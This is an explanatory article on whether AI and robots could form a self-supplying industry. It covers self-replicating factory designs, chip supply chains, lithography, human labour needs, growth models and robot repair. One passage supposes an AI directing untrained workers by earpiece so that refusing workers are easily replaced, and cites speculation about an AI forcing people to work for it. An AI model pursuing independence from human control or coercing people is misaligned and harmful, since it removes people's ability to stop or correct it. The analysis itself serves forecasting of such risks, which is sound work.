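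Existing industry is the best evidence that the list does end. Freitas and Merkle quote a researcher named Friedman, who calls the factories of the United States "an existence proof" because together they can make more factories, since otherwise there would be none. They also cite Ford's River Rouge complex near Detroit, which turned iron ore, limestone and coal into finished cars. River Rouge is weaker evidence because it made cars rather than copies of itself. American factories also now import many of their chips and machine tools, so the argument works better for the world economy than for any one country.

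Critics of the argument point out that an economy includes people, who also have to reproduce. Freitas and Merkle reply that a system that makes all its own structure counts as self-replicating, whoever controls it. That is a fair use of the word, but it limits the existence proof to matter and energy, because people supply the information closure of every existing economy through their knowledge and skills. For information, Freitas and Merkle offer a separate proof, computer viruses that spread without anyone directing them. But a virus only has to control the copying of a file, which is far simpler than running a steelworks.

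### The arithmetic of imported parts

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reports that studies from around 1979 put the achievable closure of factories in space at 90 to 96 per cent. Those factories were meant to make other products, not copies of themselves. One design, from a study on the National Space Society's website, had a human crew and would build one solar power satellite a year. Of its roughly 100,000 tons of output, 4,400 would come from Earth, a closure of about 96 per cent. Final assembly would need another 3,400 tons from Earth, lowering closure to about 92 per cent.

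Suppose a 100-tonne factory can copy itself by making 96 per cent of the copy's mass and importing the other 4 per cent. Each copy needs 4 tonnes of imports, so 1,000 copies need 4,000 tonnes. If the number of factories doubles every year, annual imports also double, from 4 tonnes in the first year to 2,048 in the tenth.

If suppliers can send only 40 tonnes a year, the factories can complete only ten copies a year. By the fifth year there are 16 factories, each able to build a copy, but there are only enough imports for ten. From then on the population grows by ten a year, however large it gets. Raising closure to 99 per cent cuts the imports to 1 tonne per copy, so the same deliveries allow 40 copies a year, but this delays the limit by only two doublings, or two years.

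A population that has stopped growing still needs imports. If 1,000 such factories each last twenty years, 50 wear out every year, and replacing them at 96 per cent closure takes 200 tonnes of imported parts a year.

Space engineers count closure by mass because they pay for launches by the kilogram. At 96 per cent closure, they have to launch only a twenty-fifth of the material. But mass is a poor measure of independence. If a 60-kilogram robot contains 60 grams of chips, machines that make everything except the chips have a closure of 99.9 per cent, but they would need a whole chip plant to reach 100. Friedman, again in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, observes that making a few ounces of microchips takes many tons of equipment, so chips are the first thing on everyone's list of parts to import. Freitas and Merkle put the ratio at roughly 35,000 to one. They expect it to be only about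 50 to one for a hypothetical molecular robot arm that makes its own parts.

Chips are very hard to make, but the machines could easily stockpile them because they are so light. The chips for a million such robots would weigh 60 tonnes, which three lorries could carry.

Jensen (2023), in *Autonomous Restructuring of Asteroids into Rotating Space Stations*, proposes landing four spider-like robots on an asteroid with a single rocket. In simulation, their number grows to 3,000 in twelve years, and they also make more than 23,500 other pieces of equipment. The legs, frames and covers come from asteroid material, using nineteenth-century methods, and Jensen claims nearly complete closure. But the first load from Earth includes several thousand circuit boards, and the robots can't multiply once those run out.

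### Two plans for the Moon

The most complete design for a factory that copies itself from raw materials is still the one a NASA team drew up in the summer of 1980. In the design, a 100-tonne "seed" lands on the Moon and unfolds into a disc 120 metres across. Five robots pave the ground by melting soil with focused sunlight, while others dig up soil and haul it in. A chemical section separates the soil into useful elements, a fabrication section casts and laser-cuts the parts, and an assembly section joins them. Solar cells provide the 1.7 megawatts the seed needs. The team assumed the seed could make 100 tonnes of its own components in a working year.

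*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* stresses that the factory was meant to produce all of its own materials, energy and parts, including chips. Supplying its own information was optional, since people on Earth could operate it by remote control.

Rare elements were the main obstacle to closing the materials. NASA's team calculated how much soil the factory must process to get enough of each element for one kilogram of product:

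*R* = *O* / (*E* × *I*)

Here *O* is the element's share of the product, *I* its share of the soil, and *E* the fraction that the chemical plant recovers. If an element makes up 1 per cent of the product but only one part in 10,000 of the soil, and the plant recovers half, then *R* = 0.01 / (0.5 × 0.0001) = 200. A 100-tonne copy would need 20,000 tonnes of soil for that element alone. If the factory had to extract all 84 elements in common industrial use, it might have taken 100 to 1,000 years to copy itself, so the designers chose materials that avoid most of the rare elements.

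The factory was also meant to repair itself. The seed includes 4 tonnes of mobile robots for assembly and repair, which unpack the factory after landing and later carry finished components from the warehouse to either a broken machine or a new one. The team's closure checklist includes whether the system can repair all its subsystems, and Freitas and Zachary (1981), describing the design, say that any credible proposal should deal with reliability and repair. They also expected that any factory would eventually fall into disrepair or become obsolete, and that people would then have to come and overhaul or replace it. A factory that could duplicate itself might largely avoid this, with copying taking the place of major overhauls and the robots handling individual breakdowns.

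How fast such factories would multiply depends heavily on how they cooperate. If each one builds its own copy, there would be 512 after ten working years, or twenty calendar years. If they all work together on one copy at a time, each new factory starts contributing sooner, and by NASA's calculation there would be more than 12,000 in the same period.

NASA calls the figures "only crude estimates", and the estimate for chips looks especially weak. One table lists the electronics plant at 3 tonnes, while Freitas and Merkle cite 7 tonnes from an appendix. Chips were much simpler in 1980, but a single lithography machine for today's most advanced chips weighs more than the entire 100-tonne seed.

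Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016), in *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*, tried to get round this by starting with machines that cannot copy themselves. About 8 tonnes of equipment go to the Moon first, including 3D printers, a metal refinery and three humanoid robots, which people control from Earth. This equipment makes a second generation out of poor alloys, so crude that it has to be two and a half times as heavy. Each later generation is more capable:

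| Generation | Target for electronics made on the Moon | What still comes from Earth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Complete machines |
| 2 | Very little, and only late in this stage | Boxes of electronics |
| 3 | 90% | Chips, and the robots' cameras, motors and sensors |
| 4 | 95% | Chips, including those for the first lithography machines |
| 5 | 99% | A last 1% of electronics |
| 6 | 100% | Nothing |

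In the model, people send a total of 12 to 41 tonnes to the Moon. With 12 tonnes, full closure takes around twenty years. By then the industry weighs 156 tonnes and has 60 humanoid robots, or up to 40,000 tonnes and 100,000 robots in the faster version. The plan has to reach 100 per cent closure because, if no chips are made on the Moon, the mass of chips to be launched grows exponentially with the industry. Within a few decades, even items as small as chips become too expensive to send.

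Metzger and colleagues call their assessment very rough, and it depends mostly on two assumptions. The first is that printers in the main scenario work at half a kilogram an hour. Printers on sale at the time managed 0.10 to 0.15, and at that speed a generation could take ten years. The second is that after a couple of decades of progress, robots will build lithography machines on the Moon as easily as people do on Earth. The model is a spreadsheet of masses, energy and production times, so it can be used to estimate how much a chip industry would help, but not to test whether robots could create one.

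### Machines that have copied themselves

The machines people have built start from much more complex parts. In 2005 Victor Zykov, Hod Lipson and colleagues at Cornell University presented the Molecubes, ten-centimetre cubes that swivel about a diagonal and attach to one another with electromagnets. A stack of four cubes built a second stack in about two and a half minutes. People placed the new cubes at fixed pick-up points, and every cube already contained a motor and processor.

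Lipson's group, now at Columbia University, has since built robots from a different module, a bar called a Truss Link that can lengthen, shorten and connect to others at its ends (*Robot Metabolism*, 2024; journal version 2025). Separate links crawled together to form a triangle and a three-pointed star, which then joined into a larger shape. A finished robot also helped a flat arrangement of links fold up into a tetrahedron. "Metabolism" refers to the robots growing by taking in links from their surroundings or from other robots. The robots cannot make links, and a person steered them from a keyboard in all the physical experiments. According to *Robot Metabolism*, a lasting population of such robots would depend on "a continued supply of robot material".

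The group's latest robots come closer to reproduction in the ordinary sense. *Robotic Budding* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes robots built from a single type of module with two powered joints and a magnetic connector. A robot of three or five modules docks with spare modules one after another until they form a second robot of the same shape, which then separates, leaving the parent with all its own modules. A human operator again gives the commands. Zhang and colleagues say the difficulty is in collecting, aligning, docking and separating modules reliably, even though the modules arrive finished and magnets pull them into place.

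The RepRap printer, by contrast, makes parts but doesn't assemble them. Adrian Bowyer started the project at the University of Bath in 2005, and in 2008 one of the printers made the plastic parts for another. It could print roughly half of its own parts, counted by number and excluding nuts and bolts. People bought the motors, metal rods and circuit boards, then assembled and adjusted the printer. The design spread around the world because thousands of hobbyists were willing to do this work. Unlike the Molecubes and Truss Links, RepRap turned a refined material, plastic, into parts of itself. But it had hardly any information closure, because people directed every step except the printing.

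### Factories where robots build robots

Gershenson and Čejková (2021), in *Artificial life*, wrote that factories in which robots construct other robots "have never existed in the real world". Yet four decades earlier, Freitas and Zachary had reported that the Japanese company Fanuc planned to open one near Lake Yamanaka. Fanuc announced in September 1980 that industrial robots there would make others almost without human intervention. The disagreement is mostly about how much of the work robots must do for a factory to fit the description.

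Fanuc expected to need 100 supervisory staff for its first year's output of $70 million. Five years later it planned to produce $300 million worth with 200 people, less than a tenth of the usual number for a factory of that output. Output per person would double, but the factory would still need twice as many people as before. A Japanese government study in the 1970s forecast a factory where a crew of ten would replace about 750 workers, and listed "self-reproduction" among the factory's abilities. The factory would still have needed those ten people and everyone who supplied it with metal and electronics.

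Makers of humanoid robots have revived the idea. Figure, an American company, said in 2025 that its humanoids would help build more humanoids at BotQ, a factory with an initial capacity of 12,000 a year. UBTech, which makes its Walker S2 humanoid in Liuzhou, China, announced the thousandth one in December 2025. The Chinese carmaker XPeng aimed to mass-produce its Iron humanoid by the end of 2026, and the German company Agile Robots planned to start making its Agile ONE in Bavaria the same year.

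A factory staffed entirely by people could reach production figures and targets like these. Self-replication depends instead on whether people or machines do each job. UBTech promotes the Walker S2 for carrying boxes, sorting parts and inspecting products. In a humanoid factory, a robot doing these jobs would replace a warehouse worker or an inspector. Threading cables through a joint or tracing a fault in a finished robot is much harder to automate, and people also set up the line and restart it when it stops.

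A humanoid contains dozens of motors, along with gears, bearings, magnets, battery cells, cameras and chips. Some companies make more of these parts themselves than others, but none makes them all. XPeng, for example, designs the AI chips in its Iron humanoid but relies on outside manufacturers to produce them. Even if humanoids did every job in final assembly, production would stop soon after deliveries of parts stopped.

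The cases can be placed on the ladder of inputs, from finished modules to raw materials:

| Case | What people supply | What the machines do | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecubes | Finished modules at fixed points | Stack four modules into a copy | Built |
| Truss Links | Finished modules; steering | Join modules into larger robots | Built |
| Robotic budding | Finished modules; steering | Join three or five modules into a copy | Built |
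| Humanoid factories | Finished parts; much of the labour | Some handling, inspection and assembly | Operating or planned |
| RepRap | Plastic, finished motors and electronics; all assembly | Print about half the parts | Built |
| Jensen's asteroid robots | Four robots and several thousand circuit boards | Mine, make the other parts, assemble | Simulated |
| Metzger and colleagues' lunar industry | Electronics and remote control, falling to nothing | Mine, refine, make parts, assemble | Modelled |
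| NASA's lunar factory | The first factory; possibly remote control | Everything, from soil to finished copy | Designed on paper |

NASA's team proposed to climb this ladder on Earth in four phases. In Phase A, a robot would assemble a copy of itself from supplied parts, and the copy would have to build another to show that it could also reproduce. In Phase B, the robot would also make other useful products. In Phase C it would receive only metal bars, sheets and ingots, and in Phase D only ore and soil. The team expected the big jump in difficulty at Phase C, which none of the machines in the table has completed. A robot that has to make its own gears needs a gear-cutting machine, and to copy itself it must also make every part of that machine.

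## How large is the smallest industry that could supply itself?

If designers keep adding machines to make the parts a factory lacks, the factory eventually needs nothing from outside, but by then it might be as large as a town or the world economy. Its final size depends more on chips than on any other part, because every robot contains them and making them takes so much equipment per gram.

### From quartz to a processor

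Chipmaking begins with quartz, which is silicon combined with oxygen. Furnaces remove the oxygen, and chemical plants purify the silicon until only about one atom in a billion is something else. Wafer makers melt the silicon, draw a single large crystal from it and cut the crystal into discs 30 centimetres across.

In a fab, machines coat each wafer with resist, a film that changes where light strikes it. They print a pattern in the resist, wash part of it away, and etch, coat or treat the material in the gaps. They repeat this for dozens of layers to build the transistors and the wires between them. An advanced processor takes more than a thousand operations and about three months. Packaging plants then cut the wafer into chips and join them to memory and to a base that carries power and signals.

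The finest layers of a chip need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light. In the printing machine, lasers hit tiny droplets of molten tin to produce this light, and mirrors from the German company Carl Zeiss collect and direct it, according to the Dutch technology news site IO+. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of these machines. LaPedus, in *Multibeam Debuts Next-Gen E-Beam Lithography Tool*, gives their price as $180 million each, or $400 million for the newest kind. The machines also need masks, the plates that carry the pattern, and another machine draws each mask with electron beams. The latest mask writers use 590,000 beams at once, according to a 2026 keynote abstract from the Austrian university Technikum Wien.

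| Stage | What happens | Who dominates it |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers | Plants purify silicon, grow crystals and slice them | Shin-Etsu and SUMCO of Japan make about half; most of the purest quartz for the melting pots comes from Spruce Pine, North Carolina |
| Masks | Electron beams draw the pattern for each layer | IMS Nanofabrication of Austria, for the most advanced masks |
| Printing | EUV light projects the pattern onto the wafer | ASML, with mirrors from Zeiss |
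| Etching and coating | Machines remove and add material, layer by layer | Applied Materials and Lam Research of the US, Tokyo Electron of Japan |
| Running the fab | Staff combine all these steps into a process that yields working chips | TSMC |
| Packaging | Plants join processor, memory and base | TSMC; Ajinomoto of Japan makes nearly all of one insulating film |

Pirrone, Fricano and Fazio (2025), in *Quantifying Systemic Vulnerability in the Foundation Model Industry*, report that Taiwan has 92 per cent of the world's capacity for making advanced chips. A new plant costs over $20 billion and takes five years to build. Their model of the AI industry, which draws on the O-ring theory in economics, multiplies inputs instead of adding them, so output falls to zero if any one input does. A self-supplying industry would be just as exposed to the loss of a single input.

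### What a self-contained chip industry would cost

In 2021 the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the American chipmakers' trade body, and Boston Consulting Group (BCG) estimated the cost of giving each major region its own complete chip supply chain. *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Supply Chain in an Uncertain Era*, their report, estimates that this would take at least $1 trillion in extra upfront investment and raise chip prices by 35 to 65 per cent. Tom's Hardware gives the range for the investment as $900 billion to $1.2 trillion, plus $45 billion to $125 billion every year. SIA and BCG thought the annual cost alone would nearly wipe out the industry's profits.

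SIA's *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2024) repeats the estimate but misstates it, saying that chips are 35 to 65 per cent cheaper than they would be with local supply chains. If local supply chains would raise prices by 35 to 65 per cent, chips are now 26 to 39 per cent cheaper.

The trillion dollars pays for several complete chip supply chains, each large enough to meet a whole region's demand. Independent machines would need only one and could start small, so the figure is too high in that respect. But it also leaves out much of what they would need, because it covers only chips. Each region would still have bought its steel, lorries and electricity from other industries, all of which would have employed people.

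A trillion dollars also looks smaller than it did in 2021. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* forecast Nvidia's 2025 revenue at about $200 billion, so the sum is about five years of the company's sales at that rate. One year of that revenue nearly equals what the five largest chip-equipment makers spent on research and plant in 25 years. The AI industry could therefore probably afford to duplicate the chain. But the equipment makers spent those 25 years learning from each generation of machines how to build the next, and a larger budget wouldn't compress all that learning into a year.

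### A chip industry with no staff

Much of what the toolmakers and fabs have learned is tacit knowledge. In the conversation between Cotra and Lee, Lee imagines that everybody who works in the semiconductor industry disappears, but the machines and textbooks remain. Lee thinks the rest of humanity could well take decades to restart the fabs, because the books leave out what thousands of specialists know about particular machines. An AI that had read everything ever written about chips would be in a similar position.

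Cotra replies that AI systems will have learned these skills before they need them, because companies can profit from automating a Taiwanese fab worker's job and will train AI to do it. Cotra also says that AI may become very good at learning unfamiliar work. It could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

Training would work best for problems that come up often. A fault that one engineer sees every few years leaves few examples to learn from, and none if nobody records it. Collier, the moderator, says that chips have thousands of inputs and that few companies have much reason to train an AI to make an obscure valve. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do those jobs, much as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing from the same broad body of text.

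Trial and error takes time, however intelligent the AI. If a wafer takes three months to pass through the fab, and the AI has to solve twenty problems one after another, each detectable only in finished chips, the work will take five years. Engineers shorten this by running test wafers through a few steps at a time and by trying many settings in parallel, and an AI could do the same. Lee's estimate of decades therefore looks too long for an AI that learns well and has working fabs to experiment in. It is more plausible for an AI that starts with stopped machines and has to restore power, gases and ultrapure water before it can test anything.

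### Would a simpler chip industry do?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that a minimal chip industry would be far simpler than today's, which developed to cut costs rather than to use fewer kinds of machine. Byrnes's example is electron-beam lithography, which draws the pattern directly on the wafer with a beam of electrons. It can draw finer lines than EUV, needs no masks, and uses a much simpler machine, but it is so slow that Byrnes imagines warehouses covering a square kilometre, filled with millions of machines, which no company would pay for but an AI might build.

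Chipmakers have known about this trade-off for decades. De Boer (2023) notes in *Multi e-beam direct write* that engineers have used electron beams for lithography since the 1970s, and that the limit has always been speed rather than resolution.

The size of the gap follows from how much electric charge the resist needs:

time per layer = (charge per unit area × area exposed) / beam current

Suppose the resist needs 30 microcoulombs per square centimetre, the pattern covers half of a 707-square-centimetre wafer, and the beam carries 10 nanoamperes. These are plausible round figures for fine work. The beam must then deliver about 0.0106 coulombs per wafer, which takes about 1.06 million seconds, or twelve days. According to TrendForce's *ASML Reportedly Demonstrates EUV Light Source That Could Lift Chip Output 50%* (2026), an EUV machine handles about 220 wafers an hour, or one every 16 seconds.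 Matching one EUV machine would take about 65,000 single-beam machines, and matching twenty would take 1.3 million, so Byrnes's "millions" is about right.

The 65,000 single-beam machines needed to replace one EUV machine would have to cost less than $3,000 each to match its price, but they cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. The gap is likely to widen, since van Gerven (2026), in *ASML hits 1,000 W in EUV source proof of concept*, reports that EUV machines should eventually process 400 to 500 wafers an hour.

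Machines with several beams are a compromise. The American company Multibeam sells one with up to three writing chambers, and LaPedus reports that it can have some 18 miniature beam columns working in parallel. Multibeam's *Our Products* gives a typical speed of one or two wafers an hour for each chamber, so 37 to 73 three-chamber machines would match the output of one EUV machine. But they draw features of about 30 nanometres, while EUV prints features of 13. The number of points in a pattern grows roughly with the square of the ratio between those sizes, so at the same speed per point, about five times as many machines would be needed, or 200 to 400.

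These comparisons all assume that the AI wants as many chips as TSMC's customers do. Suppose instead that it needs 1,000 wafers a month, each with twenty fine layers, or 20,000 exposures:

| Method | Machines needed for 20,000 exposures a month |
|---|---|
| EUV | One, busy for about four days |
| Multi-beam, with 30-nanometre features | 5 to 10 |
| Single beam, with fine features | About 8,200 |

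A wafer holds about sixty of the largest processor chips. If half work, 1,000 wafers a month would yield 30,000 good chips, enough for 15,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, which contain two each. At that rate, filling one of the 50,000-GPU buildings at Abilene would take a little over three months. A chip industry for a modest AI population could therefore do without EUV. It could also use coarser chips, made with multi-beam machines or older optical ones, though each calculation would then use more electricity.

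However, lithography is only one step in making chips. A fab that drew every pattern with electrons would still need pure silicon, resist, etching and coating machines, dozens of gases and chemicals, measuring instruments, memory chips and packaging. The electron-beam machines need vacuum pumps, very steady power supplies and computers that send the pattern to the beam, so the fab needs chips before it can make any. If each machine ran for 1,000 hours between failures, 8,200 of them would have about eight breakdowns an hour.

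Simplifying the process also weakens Cotra's first reply about tacit knowledge. Nobody has run a fab with thousands of electron-beam machines, so an AI would have no experienced workers to learn from and would have to work out the process by trial and error. Byrnes is probably right that cost explains much of the chain's complexity. The SIA estimate is consistent with this on geography, since bringing the whole chain into each region would raise prices by only about half. Neither argument shows how many different machines the smallest complete chain would need, and no one has designed such a chain.

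### Growing machines instead of building them

Living things copy themselves from common materials without chip factories or mines. Cotra therefore thinks self-sufficient AI might come first by a biological route. A superintelligent AI in a data centre could direct people and robots in laboratory research and develop tiny, partly biological machines that replicate. Lee doesn't rule this out but suspects it would need a new kind of technology and decades of work. Byrnes argues only that, since brains exist, it must be possible to grow a computing system from little more than plants and oxygen.

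A reader's comment on *The Industrial Explosion* proposes breeding fast-growing creatures the size of fruit flies, merging them into large "biorobots" and having these build ordinary factories and mines. Fruit flies can double their mass every one to three days. At one doubling every two days, a gram of flies would become a million tonnes in eighty days, but that many flies would need several million tonnes of food, so farming would then limit growth.

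The biological route is highly speculative. Organisms already copy themselves from simple inputs, and a human brain runs on about 20 watts. But no organism makes steel or runs AI software, and nobody knows how to merge flies into a robot. The biological route matters for forecasts mainly because, if it worked, the size of today's chip industry would no longer indicate how much machines need.

### How many people would still be needed?

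Until machines can supply themselves, the size of the industry also determines how many people they depend on. Cotra guesses that the number today is tens of millions, and Lee accepts that figure without offering his own count. Factory workers are only a small part of the total. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that factories making 10 million humanoid robots a year would need 40,000 to 120,000 staff, plus about 40,000 workers to build the factories. Most of the other people would work for suppliers, mines, power companies and transport firms.

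Cotra suggests that thousands of people might be enough in an industry with millions of robots, where people only do odd jobs. Almost fully automated factories already work like this, with a few workers who pick things up and put them down. Lee rejects that figure and thinks the last 1 per cent of the work would need millions of people or more, because it is spread over a great many places.

If 30 million people sustain the AI industry now and machines take over 99 per cent of the work, 300,000 people would still be needed. Reducing that to 3,000 would require machines to do 99.99 per cent of the work. Lee also cites the driverless-car company Waymo, whose software handled 99 per cent of cases correctly ten years ago and then took unpredictably long to improve on that.

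The number of people needed also depends on whether they can travel between sites. Suppose the industry has 10,000 mines, substations and plants, and each needs one person present at all hours. Filling a post around the clock takes about five people, so the industry needs about 50,000. If faults can wait a day and a crew of five can look after ten sites, 5,000 are enough. Lee's mine in Chile needs a resident worker only if its breakdowns are frequent or urgent, so more reliable equipment would reduce the number of people even if robots got no better at repairs.

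Growth, by contrast, raises the number of people needed. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, considers an economy in which people must still do one task in twenty. Workers freed from the other nineteen can move to the twentieth, so production can grow twentyfold before it runs short of labour. Binder uses this to argue that a few tasks that are hard to automate wouldn't slow growth much. But after that growth, the machines would still depend on as many people as before, though each person would support far more machinery. The number of people falls to thousands only if automation outpaces growth.

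The minimum size of a self-sufficient industry matters more once an AI can direct untrained people. A fab that relies on a few thousand specialists can't easily replace them, and it stops if they refuse to work. If an AI can tell anybody what to do through an earpiece, workers who refuse can easily be replaced. At $30,000 a year each, 10 million workers would cost $300 billion a year, and no one could hide such a workforce. A thousand would cost $30 million a year and could live on a single site. In *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (2024), Hiroshi Yamakawa, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo, raises the possibility that an AI might force people to work for it, or that people might do so willingly because its knowledge improved their lives.

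An industry may become able to supply itself without anyone noticing. Cotra expects a period in which people still do a few tasks and it is unclear how hard those people would be to replace.

### How fast could a machine industry double?

A self-supplying industry that started small might grow quickly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, published in 2025 by the research group Forethought, bases its case for rapid growth on what a robot would earn. If a robot returns 200 per cent of its cost each year, it pays for itself within six months, and owners who reinvest the earnings could double their number of robots in months. Outside investors could speed up growth further, until robot factories reached capacity.

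Payback time is a weak guide to physical growth, though. The return depends on the cost of human labour, which would fall as robots multiplied. More robots also need more factories, mines and power stations, which take longer to pay for themselves than the robots do.

Binder's method includes all of these. It uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from every other, together with figures for the equipment each industry holds. From these Binder calculates the fastest rate at which the whole economy could reproduce itself if robots did all the work. The calculation comes from von Neumann, who studied growing economies as well as self-copying machines. With a single all-purpose product, it reduces to

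*g* = (1 − *a*) / *b* − *d*

where *g* is the growth rate, *a* the share of output that production itself uses up, *b* the equipment needed for each unit of yearly output, and *d* the share of equipment that wears out each year. If *a* is 0.55, *b* is 0.5 and *d* is 0.1, then *g* is 0.8 a year, and the economy doubles in about ten months.

The full calculation in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, Binder's longer account, gives a similar answer. Its central growth rate is 0.788 a year, which doubles the economy in about ten and a half months, with factories running at the pace of a national emergency. The economy still doubles in well under two years when construction delays are included, while giving up fossil fuels brings the doubling time closer to two years than one. An economy that reinvested only half its output would double every twenty months. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part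 3* allows production methods to change and finds a doubling time of four to eight months.

Binder assumes from the start that AI can do all human work, so the figures are not a forecast of when that will happen. They also apply to an economy that has already shifted to making machines. Binder expects that, starting from today's economy, total output would take several years to double and electricity generation would take about four.

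The calculation also doesn't show how large an industry must be to supply itself, because the formula assumes that half the equipment makes half the output. Under that assumption, an economy a millionth the size of America's would grow just as fast, but equipment such as an EUV machine can't be divided that way. The growth rates in the tables therefore apply only to an industry that is already complete.

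Chips are the hardest part of this calculation. If a fab takes five years to build and the industry doubles every year, there must be 32 fabs in five years for each one running now, so 31 must already be under construction. A reader of Binder's first part argued that chipmaking could therefore limit the whole industry's growth. Binder replied that chips are a small share of total equipment and that the industry could start more plants to offset the long build times, but conceded that the problem might not show up in the tables because chipmaking is grouped into a larger sector. Another reader thought the problem might be limited to EUV, and that production of older kinds of chip might be much easier to expand.

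Estimates based on real factories predict slower growth at first. Denain and Rivière estimate how fast people could expand production, without robots building robots, if robots suddenly became very useful at the end of 2027. Building a new factory takes six to nine months in China at best, and two years or more in most Western countries. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. If every suitable reducer in the world went into humanoids, there would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière think production could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and could plausibly reach 5 to 10 million.

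Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel (2026), in *When will androids outnumber humans?*, model a later stage, in which robots help to build robots. Their condition for growth that feeds itself is

(*r* / *δ*) × exp(*Ka*) > 1

Here *r* is the number of new robots that each existing robot helps to produce in a year, *δ* is the share of robots retired each year, and *a* is the robot population relative to one billion. *K* measures how much more productive each robot becomes as the population grows. When *K* is zero, this is the replication ratio. If the ratio is above one, the population grows, but it may grow slowly. For example, if each robot helps to make one new robot every four years and a fifth of robots are retired each year, the ratio is 0.25 / 0.2 = 1.25, but the population grows by only 5 per cent a year and takes fourteen years to double.

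### When might machines become self-sufficient?

The longest forecast also has the weakest evidence. In *The Emergence of Survivable Artificial Intelligence in the Physical World*, Yamakawa (2023) lists 21 technical obstacles to an AI surviving on its own and concludes that solving the hardware problems without human help could take more than 100 years. ChatGPT, with a knowledge cutoff of September 2021, supplied the difficulty ratings, and Yamakawa calls the result provisional.

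In the 2024 follow-up, versions of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini rated the 21 technologies from 1 (needing a few months to several years) to 5 (may need over a century). In four of the five sets of ratings, every technology became harder as human help decreased, and self-replication and obtaining raw materials were among the hardest. A second run with Gemini reversed the pattern, rating the problems easiest for AI systems alone in space. Yamakawa explores why that might be true, citing abundant sunlight and the absence of regulation, but a method that gives opposite answers when repeated can't predict when AI systems could manage without human help. Yamakawa also warns against trusting the predictions too much. The list of technologies is more useful than the ratings because it includes easily overlooked needs, such as diagnosing faults and protecting equipment from weather and animals.

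Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population could exist within five years of January 2026 and is more likely than not within ten. Companies are automating physical and intellectual work at the same time, and Cotra expects AI to become much more intelligent along the way. She thinks robots are limited more by their intelligence than by their bodies, so better AI would make existing designs far more useful. She also doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years.

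Lee's median is 50 years, with less than a 10 per cent chance within 20 years and a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens. Lee's main reason is the record of earlier robots. Six years before the conversation, Lee saw Starship's pavement robots delivering lunches at George Mason University and wrote that such robots seemed about to spread everywhere. Lee thinks they needed no major breakthrough, and the company has grown a great deal since, but its robots are still uncommon. Even after somebody builds a robot with all the relevant human abilities, Lee expects that producing 100 million to a billion cheap, easily repaired ones will take another 10 to 20 years.

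The number of robots alone doesn't rule out Cotra's date. Suppose factories build 3 million humanoids in 2031, in line with the rate that Denain and Rivière call clearly achievable, and double their output every year. By the end of 2035 they will have built 93 million, close to Lee's lower figure. But this requires robots to become very useful by the end of 2027 and production to keep doubling. The robots must also last, and be able to do the final 1 per cent of tasks, for which Lee expects companies to keep hiring people.

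Lee would treat a rapid rise in humanoid numbers as a sign of having been wrong, because companies would buy humanoids in bulk only if simpler robots working alongside people were no longer the better choice. Denain and Rivière estimate that factories made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that output had been doubling every six months. But most buyers wanted them for research or marketing, so the rise is so far only weak evidence that humanoids can replace workers.

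## Why is it hard for robots to repair machines?

Many of the jobs Lee expects people to keep are repairs. A repair robot has to work on equipment that was designed for human hands and may be dirty, worn or bent. The fault may be unknown until the robot opens the equipment.

### Six stages of a repair

A failed network link is a common fault in a data centre. A long link is usually an optical-fibre cable with a transceiver at each end, a small device that turns electrical signals into light and back. Each transceiver plugs into a port on a server or on a switch, which directs traffic between servers. Hong, Sarantopoulos and colleagues (2024), a team at Microsoft, describe how technicians repair these links in *Self-maintaining [networked] systems*. Machines that maintained a data centre would also have to maintain themselves, so it is useful to compare repairing a link with repairing a worn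 elbow joint in a robot.

Before a machine can be repaired, someone or something must notice the fault. Software does this well when a network link goes dead, but many faulty links "flap", alternating between working normally and losing data. A speck of dirt on the end of a fibre can cause this. Its effect changes with temperature, humidity and vibration, so a robot sent to inspect the link may find it working perfectly. Wear in a robot arm's elbow is harder to notice because the arm loses accuracy gradually. It begins to stop a fraction of a millimetre from its target, with no obvious moment of failure.

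The next step is to locate the fault. An error report identifies the link but often not the part that has failed, so technicians start with the easiest remedy, which is to pull the transceiver out, wait a few seconds and push it back in. If the link fails again, they clean the transceiver and the end of the fibre. After that they replace the transceivers, then the cable, and finally the switch or the server's network card. Each remedy also tests whether they have found the cause, so locating the fault can take several visits. In a robot's elbow, looseness could come from a gear, a bearing or a bolt, and the repairer may have to take the joint apart to find out which.

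Reaching the part is often the hardest stage of a repair in a data centre. Sarantopoulos, Liu and colleagues point out in *Robust Optical Transceiver Manipulation in Cluttered Cable Environments* that a switch can hold up to 96 transceivers and a rack holds many switches, so hundreds of cables may hang in front of the port. Moving a cable can make it lose data, so a careless repair can cause new faults. Cables also bend unpredictably. According to *Active Cross-Modal Visuo-Tactile Perception* (2026), a cable's shape is hard for robots to estimate reliably, and most methods depend on cameras, which cannot see a cable hidden behind others. To reach the worn parts of a robot's elbow, a repair robot has to remove the covers, disconnect the wires that run through the joint and support the forearm so that it doesn't drop.

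A robot needs a good grip to remove a part. Transceivers fit standard ports, but the end that people hold is not standardised, and large cloud companies use tens of designs that differ in shape, colour and stiffness. Undoing an old joint can be even harder, because screws seize or their heads strip. Manufacturers also often press or glue parts together, which makes assembly cheaper but removal harder.

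The robot then has to fit the replacement. A fast link may have eight or more fibres in one cable, and a technician cleans and inspects each one before connecting the cable. A new cable also has to go through trays beside and above the racks. *CRAFT* (Chen, Chitambar and colleagues, 2026) explains that routing cables is still difficult for robots because cables deform and the surroundings are cluttered. Friction can also jam the cable, so the paper's gripper has rollers.

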